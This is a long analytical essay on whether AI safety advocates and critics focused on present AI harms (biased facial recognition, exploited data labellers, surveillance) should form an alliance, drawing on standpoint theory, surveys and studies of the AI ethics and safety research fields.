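A union could accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still object to how safety organisations set priorities. Critics often put this objection in terms of lived experience, the knowledge people gain from undergoing a harm rather than studying or modelling it. They think safety organisations choose their priorities by theory and calculation, and so override people who could tell them what AI is already doing. In Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a group of human-rights advocates complained that the debate on AI risk leaves out the people the technology will affect most, including refugees, disabled people and the poor. They want mandatory consultation with these groups throughout an AI system's life, with enough money and information to make it meaningful.

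The objection combines three claims. People harmed by AI may know things that experts miss. They may have a right to decide what others do in their name. And because they are suffering now, they may deserve help more than people who might suffer later. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### What affected people know

The claim about knowledge comes from standpoint theory, which the philosopher Sandra Harding and the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins did much to develop in the 1980s. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) traces it to Marxism and the women's liberation movement. Marxists had argued that workers can understand capitalism better than owners, because workers deal every day with parts of it that owners never have to see. Collins made a similar argument about Black women who cleaned white families' homes. They saw the families up close without belonging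 to them, and noticed things the families took for granted. Harding thought research starting from such lives would be more objective, because it would expose assumptions that a uniform group of scientists shares.

Standpoint theory is more modest than its critics sometimes suppose. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the Georgetown University philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò cites a textbook definition on which marginalised people have *some* advantages in gaining *some* kinds of knowledge. He also describes what standpoint theorists call the achievement thesis, which holds that a person's social position only makes an insight available, and she still has to work for it.

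As a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Joy Buolamwini found that face-tracking software could not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by gender and skin tone, and tested how well three companies' products could tell men from women. They reported in 2018 that the products misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but the worst product misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. Developers had missed the problem partly because the standard test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so a product could score well overall and still fail badly on darker-skinned people. All three companies reduced their errors within about a year.

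Buolamwini knew where to look because of her own experience, and her measurements made the finding hard to dismiss. Her case is good evidence that a safety organisation should involve people like her when it drafts rules on how companies must test their models. It is weaker evidence that someone who has suffered one harm from AI will be a good judge of a different one.

### Who gets to decide

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. Facial recognition software had matched an old driver's licence photograph of him to a blurry image of a man stealing watches. Detectives showed a lineup containing the licence photograph to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the shop's video. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

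Engineers could make the software more accurate, but Williams wrote a few months later that even an accurate system would trouble him, because he did not want his daughters' faces in a government database. The police were using the software in the name of public safety, and Williams thought that members of the public should be able to refuse it.

Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, paying him $300,000 and agreeing that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a lineup that followed directly from one. The city also agreed to review earlier cases. Williams had helped to write rules against the sequence of mistakes that led to his arrest, although the police kept the software. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* gives his arrest as the reason activists could force cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but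 San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before the arrest.

The claim about authority is an ordinary democratic principle, and a safety organisation can't answer it by pointing to its expertise. *Science* published a related editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, in 2023, when Britain had just put £100 million into a task force on advanced models. The editorial argued that the technical research agenda was inadequate, and that only an approach that also studied society could limit both the current and the potential dangers.

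But the principle creates a problem for critics who want affected communities to set the agenda. If superintelligence might kill everyone, then everyone is affected, and no group has a special right to decide what to do about it. The principle then supports public votes and treaties, and it counts most heavily against the few executives who now decide for everybody. It does give particular communities a special say over harms that fall mainly on them, such as those from facial recognition in Detroit. A formal coalition could give these communities' organisations a veto over any compromise on those harms.

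### Whose need comes first

The experience of data workers in Nairobi illustrates the urgency claim. From late 2021, OpenAI paid the outsourcing company Sama to have people read and label passages describing child abuse, murder, torture and suicide. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Some told the magazine that the job had left them with lasting mental scars and that the counselling was inadequate, which Sama disputed. Several later petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate.

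OpenAI wanted the filter to make its product safer. Work meant to protect other people therefore harmed the workers who did it, which helps explain why some critics are suspicious of the word "safety."

These workers might have a stronger claim to help than the possible victims of a future catastrophe because their injuries are certain, they were poor to begin with, and particular companies profited from their work. These reasons matter more than the fact that they are suffering now. If a factory's waste will poison children in twenty years, the delay does not make their deaths less important. If OpenAI and Sama owe the workers treatment or compensation, preventing an extinction would not cancel that debt. PauseAI does not owe them that debt, so the urgency claim is strongest against the companies. Against a campaign group, it is an argument about where a limited budget would do the most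 good for those who need it most.

### "AI and the falling sky"

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, combines all three claims. Its title comes from a fable about an animal that mistakes a falling fruit for the end of the world and starts a stampede. The five bioethicists nonetheless call for an approach that takes existential risk "seriously alongside other urgent ethics concerns", such as racial bias in policing, false medical information and threats to privacy.

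Their main philosophical target is longtermism. They argue that longtermists claim to take the standpoint of all humanity but come from a narrow part of it, and they cite a magazine's description of the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a university degree. They regard this as a failure of epistemic justice, the duty to be fair and inclusive in producing knowledge and in deciding whom to believe. People from similar places may also miss harms elsewhere. According to figures the paper quotes, an average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access, generates none. A developer in California may never find out that a system trained on such data fails to account for Mozambicans.

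Jecker and colleagues also object that longtermism rests on utilitarian premises, which they consider characteristically Western. They offer *ubuntu* as an alternative, a southern African ethic that starts from relationships within a community. On their reading, *ubuntu* allows some partiality towards people alive today, whereas a utilitarian must count everyone's well-being equally, however distant they are. In a shorter article, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, they concluded that ethicists should partner with communities who directly experience AI's harms.

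Some of this is persuasive, but the paper has weak points. The age and race of effective altruists are a reason to suspect that they have overlooked something, and no evidence at all about whether AI could escape human control. The paper quotes the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who argued that effective altruism's logic leads away from malaria nets and towards stopping a "robot apocalypse". Yet effective altruists have paid for a great many malaria nets, largely through GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Jecker and colleagues themselves list as part of the movement. (They are right that William MacAskill, longtermism's best-known advocate, has conceded that it would direct some resources away from the global poor.)

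The appeal to African philosophy can also support the other side. Jecker and colleagues cite work finding that African philosophers tend to regard past, present and future generations as members of one community. That seems like a reason to protect future generations. In the same journal, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) argued for a "multigenerational bioethics" in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*.

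The paper's most serious gap is that its argument does not cover people who are already alive. Jecker and colleagues argue that people who never exist, because AI has eliminated humanity first, are not wronged by never having existed. That may be true, but an AI would have to kill about eight billion people to eliminate humanity.

### How a calculation can outweigh testimony

Many safety advocates compare problems by expected value, multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people counts as 80 million expected deaths. An analyst who ranks problems this way can believe everything Williams and the Nairobi workers have said and still place wrongful arrests far down her list, because even ten thousand of them look small beside 80 million deaths. The workers could not change the ranking by describing their experience more fully. This is the strongest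 argument that safety organisations' priorities override lived experience, and it does not depend on anyone having behaved with contempt.

The 80 million figure includes only people who are alive now, so it does not depend on longtermism or on any concern for future generations.

Longtermists also count people who could live in the future. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that at least 10^16 people could still live on Earth if it remained habitable for another billion years. On that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives (10^16 × 10^-8), which almost no present harm could outweigh.

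Counting future people also makes the probability of extinction matter less. If the chance is one in a million instead of 1%, the expected deaths among people now alive fall from 80 million to 8,000, about as many as malaria kills in five days. Anyone who counts only living people would then have good reason to work on malaria first. With Bostrom's future people included, the same chance still represents ten billion expected lives. A sceptic would have to put the probability at or extremely close to zero to avoid concluding that extinction risk comes first. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and many of them think that a method which lets minute probabilities of vast outcomes decide everything must be flawed.

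Experts disagree widely about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In a much larger survey that it cites, roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Jecker and colleagues note that nobody can consult actuarial statistics on the question, and they quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is not a sceptic about the risk, to that effect. These figures are therefore judgements, but the lack of statistics does not make the danger small. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics such as the editors of *Nature*, who wanted to stop discussing doomsday, defends the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people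 can safely ignore it. That principle justifies paying attention to extinction but does not show that extinction should come first.

Even agreeing on the probability would not settle the ranking, because 80 million expected deaths measures the size of the problem, not how much a campaign can reduce it. A campaign that cut the risk from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, but hardly anyone can tell in advance whether a given march or advertisement will reduce the risk at all. People who negotiate a rule about police lineups have a much better idea of what they have achieved.

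Counting expected deaths also leaves out much of what affected people complain about. Williams's objection to a database of faces is about liberty, and there is no obvious way to convert a loss of liberty into a number of deaths. If people have a right not to be in the database, that right limits what the police may do to them, whatever the other priorities are.

### The limits of lived experience

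Safety advocates answer the urgency claim by pointing out that extinction would kill the same communities, including Williams's daughters and the Nairobi workers. It is therefore unfair to treat the fear of extinction as concern for other people's descendants. This is a poor answer to the claim about authority, though, because protecting people, as Detroit's police also believed they were doing, does not entitle anyone to decide for them.

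They can also point out that nobody has lived experience of an unprecedented event such as human extinction. Experience of a biased system is therefore little help in estimating whether a much more capable one would escape control. But experts also have little relevant experience, and people harmed by AI do know something about how such a disaster might begin. Williams says he held the shop's image next to his face to show detectives that he was not the man in it, and he stayed in custody anyway. People who worry about losing control of AI should be interested in how readily officials defer to a machine.

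Affected people also disagree among themselves. Surveys do not support the idea that extinction is mainly a worry of the privileged. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race and, separately, that it would reinforce society's biases.

| Group | Very concerned about extinction | Very or somewhat concerned about extinction | Very concerned about bias |
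|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14% | 43% | 37% |
| Black | 25% | 45% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 47% | 40% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 22% | 49% | 36% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 14% | 44% | 35% |
| Over $100,000 | 15% | 43% | 40% |

Black and Hispanic respondents were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be very concerned about extinction, and poorer respondents were more worried than richer ones. The racial gap nearly disappears when the "somewhat concerned" are included. The Black and Hispanic groups each had fewer than 160 respondents, so chance may account for some of the difference. Concern about bias barely varied with race. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, also found that neither income nor social class predicted people's average concern across 16 possible problems with AI.

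In each of these groups, however, more people were very concerned about bias than about extinction. Anthropic (2026), which has a commercial interest in the subject, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% worried about AI taking jobs. More of them also worried about surveillance and criminal use than about AI "going rogue." Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, likewise found that respondents were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Even people who think AI will probably cause extinction may not treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discussed a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

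People in the global South, where critics often say AI's harms are worst, tend to be more hopeful about AI than people in rich countries, which is inconvenient for both camps. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a survey of 15 countries in which Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians the most optimistic, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* describes a similar gap in trust, which remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. Stuff reported that in a 2026 survey of young people in ten African and South Asian countries, including Kenya, nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education.

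People who are optimistic about AI can also fear it. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found that 40% of Indians in Generation Z called AI's dangers "very serious", the same share as in the United States and well above China's 13%. The questions covered AI's dangers in general, so the results don't show who fears extinction.

None of these researchers set out to survey people whom AI had already harmed. An average Kenyan student may have little in common with someone who spent months labelling descriptions of torture, and national surveys cannot represent that person's views.

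### Deference to whoever is in the room

Since surveys can't establish what the people most affected think, organisations often look for someone to speak for them. Táíwò thinks this can go badly wrong. He begins with a freelance journalist who offered to give him a story she was researching because she did not know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had, he writes, they would probably not have been on the phone.

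Universities, newsrooms and conference panels select their members long before anyone decides whom to listen to. The people most affected by injustice are more likely than others to be in prison, out of work or without internet access. A member of a marginalised group who gains an influential position has usually had advantages that the rest of the group lacks, and so may be a poor guide to what they need. Táíwò argues that routinely deferring to such people contributes to "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. He also rejects the assumption that suffering makes people wise.

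Táíwò's argument applies to both sides of this dispute, although he was not writing about AI. A professor who tells Sanders what affected communities want may have little more in common with a data worker in Nairobi than Max Tegmark does. Likewise, a safety group does not consult Black Americans by getting one prominent Black academic to endorse its bill.

Táíwò accepts standpoint theory but wants people to apply it differently. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents noticed in 2014 that their tap water smelled and had changed colour. The state's environmental agency, which had some fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. Táíwò writes that residents needed the lead out of their water, not someone to celebrate their perspective. They recruited scientists with laboratories, gave their neighbours sampling kits and proved that an official report was false. Michigan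 later agreed to a $600 million settlement. As with Buolamwini's photographs, combining experience with expertise achieved more than either would have alone, and the residents still set the goal.

Data workers have begun to build something similar. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had labelled or moderated material for ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. Its members can elect a representative and remove one who misrepresents them, but they have no such control over a speaker whom another organisation invites onto a panel. A safety organisation that wants to act in these workers' name could start by asking the union what it wants and giving it a vote on any demand that concerns data work.

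## The case for alliance, full or limited to shared problems

A few leaders who do have a mandate from the people they speak for have decided that an alliance is worth having. Randi Weingarten is president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union of 1.8 million members whose delegates can vote her out. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that Weingarten wants partners because the AFT could put only so much pressure on lawmakers if it lobbied for child safety by itself. She thinks lawmakers would start to get nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some allies on the right joined in.

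Weingarten said she had helped to draft a declaration of principles on AI with the Future of Life Institute because, after months of conversations with Max Tegmark, she found the institute's outlook remarkably close to the union's own rules on classroom AI. She said the two organisations had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while" without realising it.

Weingarten could hardly refuse to work with Tegmark on principle, since she had already been willing to work with OpenAI. In July 2025 her union, the AFT, announced a training academy for teachers in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Education International's *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025). By the following May, Sparks (2026) reported, she wanted to restrict AI tools aimed at students and described classroom technology as "a huge experiment on kids".

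One gap in her reasoning, though, is that the numbers in such a coalition come from unions and churches, and the safety groups have few members to add. The Future of Life Institute's main contribution was to bring together people who would not have invited each other. Safety groups also know scientists politicians listen to, as Sanders listened to Geoffrey Hinton. These are real benefits, but a union that only wants more votes behind a child-safety bill could get many of those votes from other unions.

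### A socialist argument for taking the danger seriously

In a September article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Leigh Phillips gives the left a reason to care about the safety groups' own issue. He concedes to the sceptics that Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom proved wrong, including the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. But he points out that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is not that there are no wolves. False alarms are a reason to ask for better evidence next time, and people who ask for it have to examine it when it arrives.

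He then cites people who gain nothing from exaggerating AI's power. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned that AI could endanger the whole banking system. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has shifted its attention from ethical concerns towards cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Neither example shows that AI could cause human extinction, but Phillips argues that a reader can find extinction implausible and still conclude that advanced AI is much more dangerous than the sceptics allow. This makes an alliance easier to join, because a trade unionist who dismisses the idea of killer robots may still worry about a cyberattack that stops wages from being paid.

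Phillips argues that the left should respond with a "pincer movement" of labour power and state regulation. Hollywood's writers restrained the studios by contract without waiting for Congress, but their contract does not cover a laboratory that trains a dangerous model. A law can cover the laboratory, but inspectors may not know what to look for unless employees such as Jacob Coxon tell them. Phillips therefore warns the left against treating whistleblowers as "tech bros", and also warns against calling manual workers class traitors, a charge that some have faced for building data centres.

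A week later, *Jacobin* published Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026). It argues that AI is already wreaking havoc, and that people who overstate AI's abilities have encouraged its use in war and health care, where it isn't ready. Marcetic worries about systems that are too weak for the job, whereas Phillips worries that their makers won't be able to contain systems that are too strong. Both dangers arise when a company releases something it does not understand, so a regulator with the power to delay a release could act on either.

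### One cause for two kinds of harm

Alexander McCoy has been trying to organise the kind of alliance that Phillips wants. He was the founding head of the left coalition at Humans First, a cross-party campaign group, then helped found its successor, Irreplaceable. On his website, he lists hiring and firing by algorithm, workplace surveillance, and data centres in residential areas among his concerns. He advised a New York state senator on AI regulation in 2023. His career fits his claim that the same people work on present harms and on superintelligence, but it does not show how common such people are.

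McCoy also thinks the causes belong together because they share a source. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026), he described jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as "symptoms" of one underlying problem, a group of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody and want to concentrate a great deal of power in their companies. He thinks existential-risk advocates have been trying to address the same problem from another angle.

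Some safety advocates have developed this idea further. They argue that no AI system harms anyone until somebody builds it, gives it a task and lets it act. A few companies now make most of these decisions, and they keep the profits while other people bear the risks. This is true whether their systems are stochastic parrots or the forerunners of superintelligence. Even a stupid system might cause a catastrophe if, for instance, someone connected it to the command of nuclear weapons. People who are unsure how capable AI will become therefore have the same reason as everyone else to slow the companies down and make them explain themselves.

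Anyone who makes this version of the case concedes that the critics identified the main problem, concentrated corporate power, before most safety advocates did. This version also meets much of Nathalie Maréchal's complaint about responsibility, since the blame lies with people who run companies and not with an imaginary machine. In return, safety advocates can offer the critics a reason to intervene early. Campaigners against biased software usually have to wait until a company has deployed it, whereas a limit on research would prevent some harmful products from being built.

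Two philosophers of technology, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, argued in 2023 against treating short-term and long-term risks as a choice. They wanted both sides to assess a particular risk separately from the politics of risk, meaning who gains when people talk about it. A critic could then say that Sam Altman benefits from talk of extinction without claiming that extinction is impossible.

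If the problem is power, expert advice alone will not solve it. McCoy told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allies with constituencies that can lend it theirs. He added that conversations about extinction among rich men in San Francisco do not bring hundreds of people to a protest. Safety insiders had noticed the problem themselves. In a survey of 17 prominent experts about the field's biggest mistakes, the main complaints were that it relied on overly theoretical arguments and was too insular. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades, met Sanders in February 2026 and now campaign in public.

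Broad coalitions have stopped a technology before. In 2021 researchers at Harvard planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected together with Swedish environmental groups. The researchers called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. The opponents did not need to agree on what was wrong with the project. But AI's opponents are facing some of the richest companies in the world rather than a small academic experiment.

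The critics have much less reason than the safety advocates to seek an alliance for the sake of numbers, though writers disagree about how well the left is doing without help. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argued that the left has largely refused to engage with AI as a serious subject and has ceded the debate to the right. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* credits the left with much of the public's support for limits on AI, through its criticism of the technology's effects on workers, artists and electricity supplies. If the second account is right, the critics already have a popular movement. They might still want partners who can reach conservative voters or explain to a committee how a model works, but they can be selective.

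### Cooperation on shared problems

A critic who finds all this unconvincing can still cooperate with safety advocates now and then. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have made the most detailed proposal of this kind. They are concerned with two research fields, AI ethics and AI safety, whose members disagree along much the same lines as the campaigners do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways in which each field can treat the other:

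- Radical confrontation, in which people try to discredit the other side. It can bring out how money and prestige decide which problems count as serious, but it easily turns into personal attack.
- Disengagement, in which they decline to discuss the quarrel. They get on with their work, and their caricatures of each other survive. An ethics researcher may go on believing, for instance, that everyone in AI safety is a longtermist.
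- Compartmentalised coexistence, in which they share a conference or a committee and divide up the subjects. They can present a united front to a regulator, but nobody deals with problems that fall between the two fields, and each side can borrow the other's vocabulary without changing what it does.
- Critical bridging, in which they state their disagreements openly and look for particular things to do together, such as designing a test or drafting a standard.

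Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more bridging, but of a limited kind. They want the fields to identify "bridging problems", which neither can solve properly without the other. They do not ask the fields to merge or their members to agree on moral philosophy, and they accept that confrontation may sometimes be the better choice. They propose five bridging problems: what tests of AI systems can and cannot prove, how one safeguard interferes with another, how freely companies should release their models, what happens when many AI systems interact, and how the public can oversee companies that are racing each other.

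One safeguard can interfere with another. Companies train filters to stop chatbots from producing abusive or dangerous text. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research showing that methods of reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. This bias can come from the examples used to train a filter. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on popular collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive.

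Suppose, using invented figures, that a filter blocks 95% of requests for help with building a weapon, but also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in standard English and 4% of those in African American English. A safety team that measures only dangerous requests will be pleased with the filter, while a fairness researcher who measures only the gap between dialects will want the company to loosen it. If engineers loosen it until the 4% falls to 1%, it may catch only 80% of the dangerous requests, and each side can blame the other for the result.

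If the two work together, they can set both requirements at the start, such as a minimum rate for catching dangerous requests and a maximum gap between dialects, and then look for a filter that meets both. They might collect better examples and ask speakers of the dialect to judge them. If no filter meets both requirements, they will at least know the trade-off, and someone will have to decide openly who will be worse off. They should also ask who labels the examples, since the workers in Nairobi were injured by labelling text for this kind of filter.

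A fairness researcher does not have to believe in superintelligence to join an alliance on shared problems. A union and a safety group, for example, could jointly demand that companies both publish error rates and pay for labellers' medical care.

### How separate the researchers are

Two studies have tried to measure how much contact AI ethics and AI safety have with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers were all those from the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Some of the safety papers had not been peer-reviewed.

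They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score nearly all the papers on two scales from 1 to 4: engagement, or how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration, or how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Papers that scored 3 or more on both counted as critical bridging, and those below 3 on both counted as disengagement. High engagement with low integration counted as radical confrontation, and low engagement with high integration as compartmentalised coexistence.

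| Mode | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Only 163 papers did anything other than disengage from the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers were more likely to bridge the two fields. Similarly, among campaigners, safety groups are usually the ones proposing an alliance.

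Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4% of papers as disengaged, which sounds worse than it is. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on how a robot explores a room may leave out racial bias because it is irrelevant to the subject. Their scoring also conflicts with their definition of coexistence. They define it as involving little real integration, yet a paper needed a high integration score to be placed in that category.

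The scoring is also shaky. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with and sometimes changed their own, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. Readers who had not seen those reasons would probably agree with the model less than the later figures suggest.

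In the 163 papers, the fields engage with each other most directly on the values that AI systems should follow. About 31% of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, against 10% of disengaged ones. The fields hardly ever engage with each other on engineering. A fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers did. Bridging and confrontational papers discussed largely the same themes, so people who attack the other field are often writing about the same problems that others cooperate on.

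Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1% stayed within one camp. If the authors who wrote only on safety and those who wrote only on ethics had chosen partners from the two groups at random, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one camp.

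Much of the contact between the two fields depends on a small number of people. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one camp rose to 90.7%. If a few of these people changed jobs or fell out, much of the contact could disappear.

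More hopefully, Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors in the same network as mixed, because each author's papers, taken together, used keywords from both fields. Only 9.5% of individual papers were mixed. Keywords are a weak test, since a safety researcher can use the word "fairness" once without caring much about it. Still, the 51% figure suggests that many researchers know something of both subjects, even though they seldom write with people from the other side.

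Both studies measure researchers, not activists. Union officials and PauseAI organisers do not publish at these conferences, and their reasons for avoiding each other may have little to do with academic specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out funding, which they acknowledge may be a main cause of confrontation. Kasirzadeh lists Google DeepMind among her affiliations, which some critics would regard as a reason to distrust the proposal, although her affiliation does not affect whether a filter treats dialects differently.

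### A shared culprit and disputed remedies

The argument from a common cause proves less than its supporters hope. Corporate power helps explain why companies take risks with other people's lives, but not why a superintelligent system would be hard to control. A publicly owned laboratory with an elected board might also build one and lose control of it. AI companies also don't cause every present harm. Detroit's police chose to arrest Robert Williams, and a city could buy the same facial recognition software from a workers' cooperative.

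People who blame the same companies can want opposite things from them. The labour movement is already split over data centres. Rob Bair, who heads the council of building trades unions in Pennsylvania, told reporters that the centres "create a hell of a lot of construction jobs". In Fortune (2026), he urged communities to ask for what they need from technology companies instead of giving "a blunt 'no'". Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) finds that blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides. It also suggests that a bargain is possible, because public hostility to AI puts construction unions in a strong position to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits. But that bargain depends on the data centres being built, which many opponents want to prevent.

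The two camps can disagree in the same way about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone who fears concentrated power may want companies to release their models so that schools and small firms do not depend on OpenAI, while someone who fears misuse may want the models kept private, because nobody can recall a model once it is on thousands of computers. Anger at the companies does not settle this disagreement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a central one over how much centralised control is justified.

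Even people who share a slogan can want different things. At an event with other union leaders in April, Weingarten called for humans to be in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) also reported that Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters, wants the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi. A safety advocate could repeat Weingarten's words to call for a ban on superintelligence, but that ban would still leave O'Brien's members competing with driverless cars.

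Some remedies serve both camps, such as requiring companies to report serious failures. But the law would have to cover faulty benefits software as well as escaped AI agents, and the two camps would have to agree on that before they started to bargain.

### Who sets the terms

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants a broad movement. His main concern is existential risk, but he told Transformer that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination" and should seek out parents and people who are worried about data centres. A resident fighting a data centre might reasonably conclude that he sees her cause as one of those side roads.

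McCoy is closer to the critics. He endorses the organisers' rule that a movement should centre the people most affected because, he says, they will fight the hardest. That is a good reason to want them on the march, but it doesn't give them a say in the march's goals. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, put the objection more bluntly: "Like, how do you know how I feel?" The article itself suggests that safety advocates may have to give up some control over their own story.

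Weingarten can protect her own interests because she represents a large organisation with its own income, helped to write the text she signed, and could withdraw her support. Even so, Tegmark chose whom to invite. A tenants' group with two volunteers would be in a much weaker position, and the arguments from numbers and from a common cause don't solve that problem. Its members would need written protection, such as a veto over compromises on housing.

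Cooperation on single problems avoids some of this, because each organisation keeps its own leaders and can stop after one project. But somebody has to choose the problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew theirs from published research, and the safety papers contained almost no methods for involving affected people in decisions. Williams objected to having his daughters' faces in a police database at all, and researchers working together to test the software more rigorously would not address that objection.

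Technical researchers may also be reluctant to treat people like Williams as a source of evidence. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that the field needs more evidence about how AI affects people. But those with technical backgrounds tended to value research with human subjects less, and they worked with other disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so their respondents were probably more open to such work than most.

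## Why some AI safety advocates also reject a broad coalition

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI would reject an alliance with unions and tenants' groups even if those groups wanted one, because they expect the larger partners to take it over. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, has made the fullest case against joining such an alliance. He began by arguing that safety advocates should not build a popular movement of any kind.

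### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025, as safety groups were turning from private lobbying to public campaigns, Leicht urged them to stop and their funders to keep away in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He accepts that the public wants AI regulated, but most people want this for their own reasons, such as fear for their jobs, concern for the environment or dislike of large technology companies. A movement big enough to worry politicians would have to recruit these people, and Leicht doubts that complicated arguments about losing control of AI could win them over.

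He then argues that people join a movement because of a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge it by whether it is getting what it demanded. Leaders who change the demand look like traitors, so it tends to stay the same. Safety advocates need to change theirs often, because the technology changes. In 2023, when a model's abilities depended mostly on the size of its training run, a new campaign might have demanded strict rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies have since found that they can also get better results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers. A dangerous system could therefore stay under the limit, and the campaign would still be defending an outdated rule.

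Campaigners on other subjects can change course because they have a public measure of success. In Leicht's example, if road deaths stay high after a seatbelt law, everyone can see the reason to move on to speed limits. Extinction risk has no such measure, so Leicht expects a safety movement to get stuck on old demands or drift towards the anti-corporate causes that attracted most of its members.

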